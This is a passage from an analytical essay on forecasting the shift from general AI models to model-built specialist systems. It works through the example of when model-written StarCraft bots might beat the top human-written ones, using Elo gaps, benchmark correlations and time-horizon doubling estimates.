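About 84% of uses would move to specialist systems, nearly all of them payments. But those uses account for only 31% of what the company would spend on the general model, because each legal question costs much more. Two forecasters could therefore both be right if one reported that specialist systems are taking over this company and the other that general models still do most of the valuable work. A forecast has to state whether it measures uses or spending before anyone can score it.

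It is also easier to tell which variable new evidence should change. Evidence that models can handle longer tasks changes $b$, while a good public test for legal answers would change $e$. The compiled-output reading is a sensible starting point for $b$, since stronger builders have usually written better tools. If expert effort in a domain has remained useful through several new models, the forecaster should lower $b$ there for a builder that has to start from nothing.

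The method has several weaknesses. Its parts affect each other, because a stronger builder can write evaluators as well as tools, and may also do the job directly for less. The tools can also improve the builder. Whitfill and Wu mention that AlphaEvolve's discoveries cut the time to train a language model by 1%. The effect is small, but it means the second forecast feeds back into the first. Falling prices also create new uses, so $N$ won't stay constant.

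A more serious problem is that general trends can be poor predictors of performance on a particular task. Among the nine models in the October StarCraft test, scores barely rose with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used summary of model ability. McPheeters reports a rank correlation of 0.26, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was near the top of Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, but near the bottom at writing StarCraft bots. Nine models are too few for a precise estimate, but a forecast based on the index alone would have ranked these nine badly.

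The chance that an evaluator will exist is even harder to estimate, because usually somebody has to decide to build one, and there is no trend line for such decisions. The method also doesn't establish whether the bitter lesson is true. A forecaster can use it to predict correctly that a company will use more specialist systems without knowing whether human knowledge or search contributed more to those systems.

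### When will model-written bots win at StarCraft?

StarCraft is a good exercise because the evaluator is strict and the best human-written bots are still clearly ahead, but the question needs exact terms. Suppose a bot counts as model-written if no person edits its code or suggests strategies, and it must win more than half of its games against the October 2026 versions of Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain, on maps its builder didn't practise on. Fixing the versions matters because their human authors may soon use models to improve these bots. The terms should also state, before anyone sees a result, whether the builder may train a neural network.

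Time is the other condition. GPT-6 Astra had a 7% win rate against these three bots after an hour of work per bot, which puts it about 450 Elo points behind. Nobody has published how fast successive models are closing that gap. If they gained 30 points a month, they would draw level around January 2028, or around April 2029 at 15 points a month. McPheeters now scores every model against the same set of opponents, so a few more releases should show whether either rate is realistic.

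A supporter of the return reading would ask how many hours people put into the three bots, which of their rules took longest to get right, and whether the builder can read the code of strong bots or has to rediscover their tricks. If much of a bot's strength comes from knowledge gathered over years of tournaments, an hour of practice games is a poor substitute, and a better model may not help much.

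A supporter of the compiled-output reading would base forecasts on general ability and the amount of search. Two tests are probably better to follow than the broad index, because the StarCraft scores correlate more closely with them. One is a set of olympiad programming problems in C++, and the other is WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Progress on these tests might give early warning.

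Time horizons give another rough estimate. Suppose that models can now manage a 10-hour programming job and that a top bot represents 2,000 hours of skilled work, though both numbers are guesses. The horizon would have to grow 200-fold, or about 7.6 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, that takes until mid-2029. If computation stopped growing, each doubling might take 285 days, which would move the date to late 2032. These dates may be too late, since a builder can make one small improvement at a time and test each one in practice games instead of writing the whole bot in one go.

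Under the two-part method, the obstacle for StarCraft is low volume, not the evaluator. Hardly anyone needs a great many games played well, so no company has a commercial reason to pay for hundreds of hours of a strong model's time. Builders might be good enough long before anyone pays to show it. If someone is willing to pay and the builder's time is unlimited, 2028 or 2029 is a reasonable central guess. The date should be later with the one-hour limit.

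One experiment would improve this forecast more than further argument. The same model would write bots in one hour and in 100 hours, with and without the source code of the three human bots. If 100 hours without the code closed most of the gap, forecasters should follow trends in search and model ability and move the date earlier. If the extra hours helped only when the model could read the code, forecasters should instead follow how much human work is available to copy, and move the date later for builders without it.
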